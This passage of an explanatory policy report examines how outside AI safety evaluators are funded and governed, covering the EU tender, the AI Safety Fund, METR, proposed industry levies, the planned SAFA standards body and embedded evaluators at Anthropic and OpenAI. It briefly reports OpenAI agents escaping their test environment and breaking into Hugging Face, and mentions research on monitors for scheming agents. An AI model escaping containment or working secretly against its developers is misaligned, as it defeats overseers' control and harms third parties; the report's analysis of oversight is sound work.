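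This division of work lets the government help set the questions without needing enough staff to test every model. But the developer decides whether to take the test and whether the US institute sees the result, so a company could share a good score and keep a bad one private. If developers also paid for the tests, Scale AI would have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat, in addition to its interest in selling data to developers.

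The choice of Scale AI also became awkward in June 2025, when Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a 49% stake in the company. Meta's rivals would have good reason to hesitate before giving Scale AI access to an unreleased model. A government that relies on a private tester needs a contract that lets it end the arrangement if a developer buys a stake in the tester.

### The EU's €9 million tender

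The EU AI Office belongs to the network but also hires outside specialists. Its tender for help with AI safety was worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the tender's six parts covered particular risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of human control, harmful manipulation and broader risks to society. The sixth was for software to run the tests. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives values of €1.8 million each for the parts on weapons and loss of control and €2 million for the part on hacking, which leaves about €3.5 million for the other three.

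The law behind the tender gives the AI Office an advantage over a voluntary scheme such as Scale AI's, which depended on developers coming forward. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the procurement notice for the tender, explains that the office may evaluate general-purpose models and investigate serious risks. The Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict the availability of its model. Contractors therefore work for a public body with some power over the companies whose models are tested.

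FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the consortium that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its partners include SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and SecureBio, which announced its part in February 2026 (SecureBio, 2026). FAR.AI's role resembles a prime contractor's, but its partners carry more of the risk than ordinary subcontractors would, because the Commission normally makes organisations that bid together jointly responsible for the whole contract. The AI Office can hold the group to a contract, which Singapore could not do with the other institutes.

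If the consortium receives the full €1.8 million over its three years, it will have €600,000 a year to divide among at least six organisations, an average of no more than €100,000 each. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, a year's funding would pay for one or two limited examinations of a model and leave little or nothing for the consortium's other work.

That other work is substantial. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the group will study how an attack might happen, help set thresholds for concern, develop tests, try to defeat models' safeguards and brief the Commission on new risks. People who set a threshold and also test models against it save time because they know exactly what it means, but they may overlook a flaw in their own reasoning. The AI Office could ask a second group to check the most important results, as the Health Effects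 Institute does with its studies.

SecureBio had already won a contract from CAISI to develop tests of biological risks. It makes sense for the United States and the EU to hire the same specialists when there are so few of them. But if both use SecureBio's tests, matching results will be weaker evidence than if the tests came from two unrelated teams.

### When one government changes course

Public funding protects an institute from developers but leaves it exposed to politics. CSIS reported that in October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies asked Congress to establish the US institute in law before the end of the year. The Trump administration later renamed it CAISI and moved its emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. In July 2026 its director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of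 America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Shortly afterwards, the leading AI companies announced plans for a standards body with which CAISI may have to divide its work.

The British government, by contrast, promised its own AI Security Institute an additional £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than ten times the value of the EU's tender, but it supports a whole institute, while the tender pays for a set of contracts. The announcement followed security incidents during tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the government may lose interest when such incidents are in the news less often.

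The network coped fairly well with the change in Washington. Between November 2024 and July 2025, the United States went from helping to lead an exercise to taking no part in one, but Singapore and Britain carried on. Each institute contributed its own staff and tests, so the American absence did not cause a shortfall in a common budget. The Health Effects Institute would find it much harder to survive losing its EPA money.

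The network still depends on a few of its ten members to keep going. Only Singapore and Britain helped to lead all three exercises, and Britain is now also the coordinator. Britain's new funding will probably make the other members rely on it more. If a later government cut the British institute's budget, the network could lose its coordinator and one of its two regular leads at once.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. They propose this mainly to make the participants more independent, but it would also give the network more institutes that could take over when a lead drops out. It would slow the work somewhat at first, since Canada or Kenya would have to set up and check test runs that Singapore already knows how to do.

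## Paying for outside AI tests: the AI Safety Fund, donations and proposed levies

Tax funding makes a government institute financially independent of the developers whose models it tests, but evaluators outside government need other sources of money. In October 2023, four developers and several philanthropic donors set up a common fund for these evaluators under an independent manager. Within two years the manager announced its own closure, and the developers' association took over the fund. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, refuses developers' money and relies on donations. Several writers now propose a larger, permanent fund that the leading developers would pay into but not control.

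### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in a joint statement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The four companies were the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They pledged more than $10 million together with Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn, and the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, although the Packard Foundation had not yet formally committed its share. The companies expected more contributors. Almost three years later, Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* still gave the total as "$10 million+", without a breakdown by donor.

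Earlier in 2023 the companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. They presented the fund as part of keeping that promise. The fund would mainly pay for new ways to test models, including red teaming, in which testers probe a system for harmful abilities.

The Meridian Institute ran the fund. It could be described as an independent manager because it neither provided the money nor did the research. Developers still had a voice through an advisory committee, which included experts from AI companies, independent experts and people with grantmaking experience. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) also describes the Forum as a partner whose member companies would contribute technical expertise.

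The fund has made two rounds of grants. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the first went in April 2024 to researchers the fund had approached, for work on testing methods. The fund supported research only on already deployed models, so researchers could not use the grants to try a new test on a model before its release, when a bad result could still delay the launch.

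For the second round, the fund invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The last call closed in January 2025. Meridian announced its closure that June, and the Forum began managing the fund directly. In December, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients from more than 100 applicants. The recipients shared more than $5 million, an average of more than $450,000 each.

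Three of the recipients, FAR.AI, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, also belong to the consortium that works on weapons risks for the EU AI Office. The EU pays them with public money, but they have also received grants from a fund that developers helped finance. With so few specialists available, a rule against hiring anyone who had ever received such a grant would have excluded much of the consortium.

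The second round was slow compared with the pace of model releases. Eleven months passed between the closing date and the announcement, though the winners may have heard earlier. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months, so a typical leading developer would have released about five models in those eleven months.

### What the change of manager shows

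Until June 2025, Meridian, which has no AI products to sell, managed the grants with advice from a committee that included developers. Since then, the developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum, has managed them. It is unclear who chose the second round's winners, because Meridian issued the calls for proposals and the Forum announced the results. The Forum refers to a "rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers.

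The published safeguards (a separate manager, a mixed advisory committee and a promise to make research results public) date mostly from Meridian's time as manager. In August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's account of the fund described no replacement for Meridian and no rules on conflicts of interest. The Forum may have unpublished rules, but applicants and the public can't rely on them without seeing them.

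The change shows that a fund can lose its independent manager and come to be run by an association of its funders, though not that the Forum favoured anyone. One of the grants went to Apollo Research for monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, work whose results could embarrass developers.

Favouritism is now easier, though. A reviewer who answers to the developers could pass over an applicant that had criticised one of them, and outsiders would struggle to notice because they don't know who else applied. The Forum also decides how to spend the remaining money, and plans to fund "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent bottlenecks. It could exclude a subject its members dislike when it sets the scope of these projects, without having to reject any proposals.

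A testing body could prevent this by deciding at the start who will appoint a new manager if the first one closes. For example, its founding agreement could give a university or a public auditor 90 days to choose a replacement. Until then, existing contracts would continue but no new awards would be made. This would matter more for a testing body than it did for the AI Safety Fund, which paid for research on methods rather than verdicts on particular models.

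### METR's donations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies.

That policy received more attention in August 2026, when METR reported on a security incident at OpenAI. The company's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor for the investigation, and METR said it took no payment from the company, according to CNBC. METR's *Featured Research* also lists the report among its risk assessments and rules out compensation for that work.

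METR does accept free use of the companies' models, and describes the amount as significant. As with other in-kind contributions, a developer could withdraw free access after an unwelcome report. METR would then have to pay the normal price, if the developer still let it use the models.

METR's budget is harder to establish. METR's *Updates* confirms that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. CNBC, citing METR's most recent tax filing, puts its 2024 contributions at $13.6 million, and METR's own pages don't give yearly totals. The commitments may cover several years, so METR's yearly funding may not have grown fivefold. The $71 million would provide $14.2 million a year if spread over five years, slightly more than METR received in 2024, or $35.5 million a year if spread over two.

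METR's first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors. In October 2024 the group committed about $38 million to METR and the research organisation RAND for a joint project. RAND (2024) reports the total but not how the two would divide it. METR's other supporters include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU AI Office. Two of its supporters, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, have also backed the AI Safety Fund.

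METR's rules on donors have become stricter. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from developers' employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of the funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This ban does not by itself exclude investors, who may also lose money if an evaluator reports that a company's model is dangerous.

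Most donors have no model to sell, so they have less reason than a developer to want a lenient report, but they may have other preferences. Someone who donates because she fears AI will escape human control may be more interested in alarming results than reassuring ones, and donors together can steer an evaluator towards the risks that worry them most. Kalkar and colleagues consider political and ideological conflicts harder to identify than financial ones, which an evaluator can manage by disclosing them and keeping the people who have them away from the work.

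Outsiders also need to know how much each donor gives. METR names many of its donors but not the amounts, so outsiders can't calculate what share of its income it would lose if the largest donor left. Epoch AI, a non-profit that researches trends in AI, lists every donation of $70,000 or more in *Funders*, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Such a large gift makes Epoch AI more dependent on one donor, but publishing the amount lets readers take that into account.

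More donations would not immediately produce more tests. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised.

### How a common fund could collect money

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small for the work outside evaluators need to do. They propose that developers pay into a common fund instead. According to CNBC, Anthropic has also said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". The proposals differ over how to calculate each company's payment and whether the law should require it.

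Koivula and Tlaie suggest that companies contribute 0.05% of what they invest in developing general-purpose AI. A company that invests $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, and one that invests $100 billion would pay $50 million. They say these sums are similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. The fund would grow as developers invested more, so nobody would have to renegotiate the total each year.

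One weakness of this formula is that some developers rent computing from other companies. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. If the formula counted only data centres and equipment a developer bought itself, much of that spending could escape the levy. The rules would need to include rented computing without charging both the developer and the data centre's owner for the same machines.

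Kalkar and colleagues would base a company's fee mainly on the expected work, which would depend on how many families of models it had, how much it had changed them, what access the evaluators needed and how complex the tests were. A sliding scale would keep the fee proportionate for smaller firms. Charging by expected work ties the fee to the cost of testing, but gives developers a reason to describe a major change as a minor update. The manager would therefore need the right to check the description and raise the fee.

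They want legislation to make payment compulsory and due in advance. Their main precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Those companies must fund it or face legal action. Drug companies have also paid fees since 1992 towards the US regulator's reviews of their clinical trials. In both cases a single company can't avoid paying by withdrawing, although the industry can still lobby for lower fees.

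The American state AI laws that Kalkar and colleagues describe do not go that far. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets it designate independent verification organisations but does not require developers to use them. Illinois will require large developers to have yearly outside audits from 2028, but a developer that hires its own auditor still has influence over that auditor, which a common fund is meant to remove.

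Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with a contract, because developers could sign one before any law existed. They propose that participating developers pay into a pooled fund for evaluators who work inside the companies with the power to halt certain actions. An independent body would administer the fund. Its own money would come from a levy on the developers and on large investors such as pension funds, under two conditions:

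- No contributor may supply more than 20% of the money.
- Contributors must commit two years of funding before the body publishes its first judgement.

These conditions are for a body that judges companies' public answers about who can stop a dangerous project. Rosenbacke and colleagues say this body would not evaluate models, which would cost far more. The conditions could still be useful to a testing body, because both bodies have to survive criticising the companies that pay them. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a developer might withdraw rather than obey an expensive order to stop.

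### Who would spend it

The proposals share the principle that a developer should not pay its own evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit manage the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. They also propose a protected way for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

The proposal cites Meridian's original role in the AI Safety Fund as its precedent for the non-profit. It was published on 31 July 2025, the month after Meridian announced its closure. It also suggests that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. That would be quick, but the Forum now manages that fund itself, so it would have to give up control before the new fund could be independent.

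Kalkar and colleagues describe a selection process in which evaluators would bid for work by submitting a test plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject bids from evaluators without the necessary skills, security or staff, then compare prices. If several evaluators qualified, they would take turns or compete under published rules. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not choose a replacement.

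The fund would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data and when it delivered its final assessment. Payment would depend on whether qualified people had followed the agreed plan. Nobody would earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The manager would not see the findings, which would make it harder to reward an evaluator for them.

Kalkar and colleagues divide the fund into five accounts: tests, a protected reserve, shared methods and support for new evaluators, public reporting, and administration. The reserve would pay for repeat tests and for investigations after an incident, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto its use. Repeat tests should have separate funding because the Gujarat reform, which sharply reduced false pollution reports, combined pooled payment with independent re-measurement. If repeat tests came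 out of the main budget, a manager short of money might cut them first.

The manager's position in this design is less convincing. It would have separate governance but would sit under the body that licenses evaluators and reviews their work. An evaluator that fell out with that body could lose its licence, and could also lose future assignments after a bad review. Placing the manager in a completely separate organisation would reduce this risk, but that organisation would need its own offices and accountants.

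In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues also call for new payment models and for consortia of auditors. A consortium could make its members less dependent on any one customer. If an evaluator with an income of $5 million gets $1 million from one developer, losing that customer would cut its income by 20%. If four such evaluators pooled their income, the same loss would be 5% of the total. The advantage disappears if all four depend on the same few developers and those developers leave together.

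### An illustrative $100 million budget

Suppose five developers agree to fund a testing body with $100 million a year. That is as much as a draft American law would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The revenues below are invented.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Payment if split equally | Payment if split by revenue |
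|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $20 million | $50 million |
| B | $25 billion | $20 million | $25 million |
| C | $15 billion | $20 million | $15 million |
| D | $7 billion | $20 million | $7 million |
| E | $3 billion | $20 million | $3 million |
| Total | $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million |

The equal split would burden the smallest company most. Developer E would pay 0.67% of its revenue, while developer A would pay only 0.04%. If the companies split the cost in proportion to revenue, each would pay 0.1% of its revenue, but developer A would supply half the budget.

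Now suppose the body has a reserve of $50 million, enough for six months of spending, and developer A leaves after a critical report. If the others keep paying the same amounts and the body doesn't cut its spending, the reserve has to cover A's missing payment:

- With an equal split, the body loses $20 million a year and the reserve lasts 30 months.
- With a split by revenue, it loses $50 million a year and the reserve lasts 12 months.

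The number of months a reserve can cover lost funding equals its size, in months of total spending, divided by the share of the budget lost. A six-month reserve would last 30 months if the body lost 20% of its budget, and 12 months if it lost half. With a split by revenue, the body would need a reserve of $125 million to last 30 months.

The remaining companies could pay more instead. With an equal split, each company's payment would rise from $20 million to $25 million. With a split by revenue, each payment would double, which might persuade another company to leave. The threat of A leaving would therefore give it considerable influence, even if it had no vote and never saw a report in advance.

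A 20% cap like the one Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest would limit that influence, but five developers could meet it on their own only by paying equal amounts. If one left, the other four would each pay 25%, exceeding the cap. If the developers kept the split by revenue but capped A and B at $20 million each, the five would raise $65 million. The remaining $35 million would have to come from at least two other contributors, such as governments or foundations, because one alone would exceed the cap.

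Governments could also pay half, as they were meant to do at the Health Effects Institute. Developer A would then pay $25 million under the revenue formula, and the $50 million reserve could cover the loss of that payment for 24 months. That is twice as long as it would last without government funding, but only if the governments keep paying.

Payment in advance helps whichever formula the founders choose. If the developers deposited two years' money, $200 million, before the body began work, A's departure would not reduce spending until that money ran out. A written promise to pay would be weaker, because the body might have to sue A to collect. After 18 months, however, only six months of prepaid money would be left. To bring it back up to two years, the developers would have to pay at the start of each year for the following year. Even if A left just before its next payment was due, the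 body would then have at least a year of full funding left, and could use the reserve after that.

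## The AI companies' planned standards body and the evaluators they hire themselves

No leading developer has yet joined the kind of permanent common fund these proposals describe. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body instead, and in the meantime OpenAI and Anthropic are choosing outside evaluators to work inside their companies. A standards body needs rivals to agree on common rules. Developers can hire evaluators separately without such an agreement, but this gives each developer power over the people who examine it.

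### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. He preferred it to a new federal agency, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The body would test the most powerful systems before their public release. Hassabis thought industry would have to provide most of the money, because the body would need highly skilled staff and a lot of computing, The Straits Times reported. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. In August he stepped down from running Google's AI efforts, and he now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

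OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on the idea for a standards body. Since then, other outlets have mostly repeated a single article in The Information, which relied on unnamed sources. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled because a draft White House executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese summary of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), places more emphasis on public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. It adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government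 got further involved. The lack of government oversight may therefore be temporary.

SAFA would have four main tasks, according to 李:

- support tests by outsiders before a model's release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- turn the companies' voluntary safety promises into specific practices
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should also test models. The US government's CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models. They want SAFA's tests to supplement CAISI's, but nobody has settled how the two bodies would divide the work. If SAFA did test models, it would both write the rules and apply them, which are mostly separate jobs in sport.

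Membership is also undecided, but SAFA's first round of members is not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and these developers' models could come under its standards later if they became capable enough.

### Candidates without a job description

The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, and have also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. Other names under discussion for the senior posts include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David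 Friedberg. 李 cautions that the companies had not contacted everyone on the list and that some may no longer be under consideration.

The reported candidates for scientific adviser show how hard it is to find an expert without ties. One is Beth Barnes, who founded METR. If SAFA sets the qualifications for auditors, she would advise on rules that determine whether METR and its competitors get work. The other is Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. He would have links to one of the companies under SAFA's standards and to the government body that SAFA may have to share its work with.

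The reports give much less detail about what the chief executive could decide. If the three founders had to agree unanimously, any company could block a test that its next model might fail. Under majority voting, two competitors could set a threshold that only the third company's models would fail. A chief executive with authority over methods would avoid both problems, but only if the founders could not dismiss her for using it, and Krishnan's or Rice's prestige would not prevent that.

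A news aggregator reported a formal launch of SAFA in October, but no established outlet appears to have confirmed it. In November OpenAI still said that no standards existed for evaluators who work inside AI companies. That is consistent with SAFA still being planned, but it could also have launched before writing any standards.

### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

FINRA is a private body funded by the firms it regulates, but US law backs its authority. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and a firm that FINRA expels usually cannot stay in that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

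| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms that deal with the public | No legal power to make anyone join |
| Money | Mainly fees from members | No published formula; Hassabis expected mostly industry money |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | No published rules |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | No published powers |
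| Government supervision | SEC approves most rules, hears appeals and inspects FINRA | None planned at launch |

SAFA could copy FINRA's fees and board on its own. FINRA reserves some industry seats for small firms and some for large ones, and SAFA could likewise reserve seats for small developers or for developers of open models. It would need help from Congress to copy compulsory membership or SEC supervision, which stop a member from leaving after an unwelcome decision. Customers or insurers could press companies to join by requiring SAFA's approval, but that would take time and would not affect a company that didn't need those customers or insurers.

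A body with few members also depends more on each one. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it could do without almost any one of them. If SAFA's three founders split the cost equally, each would supply a third of the money, well above the 20% limit that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. If one left, the other two would each have to pay 50% more.

The comparison is also weak because FINRA mostly polices brokers' conduct, by examining their records and punishing them for misleading customers. Judging whether an unreleased AI model could help someone attack a power grid is a different kind of work, with far less agreement about method. FINRA has also failed badly in its own field. After the financier Allen Stanford's fraud collapsed in 2009, a committee of FINRA's own board found that FINRA examiners had missed several opportunities to investigate his brokerage firm. Legal powers and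 SEC supervision, which SAFA would initially lack, therefore don't guarantee competent examination.

### Objections from Meta, Nvidia, Cohere and critics of self-regulation

Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, with no public or private body in charge of them all. Huang similarly said that a company shouldn't release a product if it isn't confident the product is safe, as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

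This works best when the company can tell that a product is dangerous and would itself bear the cost of an accident. It also covers only harm that follows release, so it doesn't cover cases like the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Meta and Nvidia have commercial reasons to oppose a body led by others, since Meta competes with SAFA's founders and Nvidia sells chips to AI developers. The founders also have commercial reasons to support it.

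Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. Developers of open models fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a deeper examination costs at least $1 million, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 5% for one that earns $20 million.

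SAFA could address the complaint about cost by charging developers according to revenue and testing only models above a published level of ability. Designing the rules is harder. For example, a standard might require developers to be able to withdraw a model after finding a flaw. Google could comply by switching the model off, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Supporters of the rule could reasonably say that this makes open models riskier, and Cohere could just as reasonably ask why its competitors should decide.

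Stan reports that Bill Gates thinks self-regulation is not enough for AI, and that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight in September. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing association, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to respond to public worry. The Forum had already promised work on safety standards, so SAFA's founders would need to explain what a second body could do that the Forum could not.

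The main argument for SAFA is that, for now, the realistic alternative may be no common standard. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, wants government to license evaluators, but he told CNBC that it was worthwhile for companies to learn to work with evaluators in the interim. If Congress later passed a law, a regulator could adopt methods SAFA had tried out. The risk is that legislators would treat SAFA as a reason not to pass a law.

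### Antitrust limits on rivals acting jointly

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Setting a common standard is usually legal, because buyers benefit from knowing that products meet it, but courts look closely at how the competitors chose it.

Companies can sway a standards body's vote to keep out a competing product, as they did in the dispute behind the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head*. A fire safety association was deciding whether its influential electrical code should permit plastic tubing for wires. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The court held that the leading maker of steel tubing was not immune from an antitrust claim. The association had hundreds of voting members and formal procedures, while SAFA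 would have three founders, all selling competing products, and would decide which models need evaluation.

A safety motive is not a complete defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the same court struck down a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. Agreeing on how to test for hacking ability therefore carries fairly little legal risk, but an agreement among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models by six months would be much riskier, because it would limit what they offer customers, even if all three sincerely thought the delay was necessary.

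FINRA has some protection from antitrust law that SAFA would lack. Courts have held that antitrust law gives way in parts of the securities business that the SEC actively supervises. A 2004 law lets standards bodies, even those without a supervisor, limit the antitrust damages they can face by notifying the government of their work. To qualify, a body must be open, balance different interests and have an appeals process. The law does not protect the companies that take part.

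These limits are a reason to give SAFA's staff real authority. If the staff set the thresholds and see each developer's plans, the founders would find it harder to use the body against a competitor or to learn when its next model is due. Each company would still have to decide its own release dates, unless a government took responsibility for the decision.

### Anthropic and Accenture

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access much like an employee's, while most evaluators test a model from outside. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators such access permanently, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same.

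Six days later Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and assess whether the models act as intended. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can follow a model through training, see how the company makes decisions and speak directly to staff. A test of a finished model shows none of this. An evaluator inside the company could notice, for example, that managers had shortened a safety review to meet a launch date.

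Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic prefers pooled or government funding in the long term, but it will pay Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

Anthropic and Accenture were already doing business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accenture therefore earns money by helping customers adopt the product that Faculty will examine. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, Accenture could lose those customers as well as its evaluation contract. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had a similar conflict when they also sold consulting to factories.

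On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for an embedded evaluator's independence. Under these conditions, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. SAFA would fail the governance condition if it tested models itself while its founders ran the board.

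Hiring a company like Accenture still has advantages. It can supply more staff than a small non-profit, and probably earns enough elsewhere to survive losing one contract. The arrangement is not exclusive. Accenture plans to work for other developers, and Anthropic plans to use other evaluators and is in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

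### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table combines the accounts in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | Work | Limits or gaps in the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
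| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Analysing models during training to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access", without a clear definition |

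Goodfire's role is close to consulting, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers and part of its job is to improve the models. It will also publish what it finds. But an organisation that helped correct a model's behaviour has an incentive to conclude that the correction worked, so someone else should check the result.

Critics objected mainly that this was not the employee-level access Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem quietly would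 have good reason not to contact Apollo.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and can request a company statement about something they have learned informally. According to ITPro, OpenAI says that assessors can receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models where an evaluation needs them. This access is valuable, and most outside testers never get it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners but agrees that the arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones is harsher. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the limits the magazine describes come largely from the companies' own announcements.

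Longer access would be an improvement on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, where the outside team first had two days at OpenAI and eventually six. The team had so much material to read that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for publication, delays before disclosure, disputes, and conflicts of interest. It is sensible to put these rules in writing before the work starts. An evaluator may find a weakness that criminals could use, and the developer needs time to fix it before it becomes public. A fixed delay would provide that time without giving the developer a veto over publication.

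The developer can also shape a report by withholding information. If OpenAI doesn't share a document, Apollo can't quote it, however strong its right to publish. A partial remedy is for every report to list what the evaluator requested but did not receive, with the developer's reason. Readers could then tell whether the evaluator found no problem or was unable to look. Statements from OpenAI about informal discoveries could also help, since the evaluator could cite them as evidence instead of relying on an office conversation. But the evaluator should be free to say when it disagrees with the company's wording.

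Lawsuits give developers another reason for caution. California sued OpenAI in the week the company announced the agreements, and the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". An evaluator's frank account of another incident could help the state's case. OpenAI's lawyers are therefore likely to want a say in evaluators' reports, even if its safety researchers would be happy to publish them.

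### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside team. The two sides give very different accounts of the dismissals.

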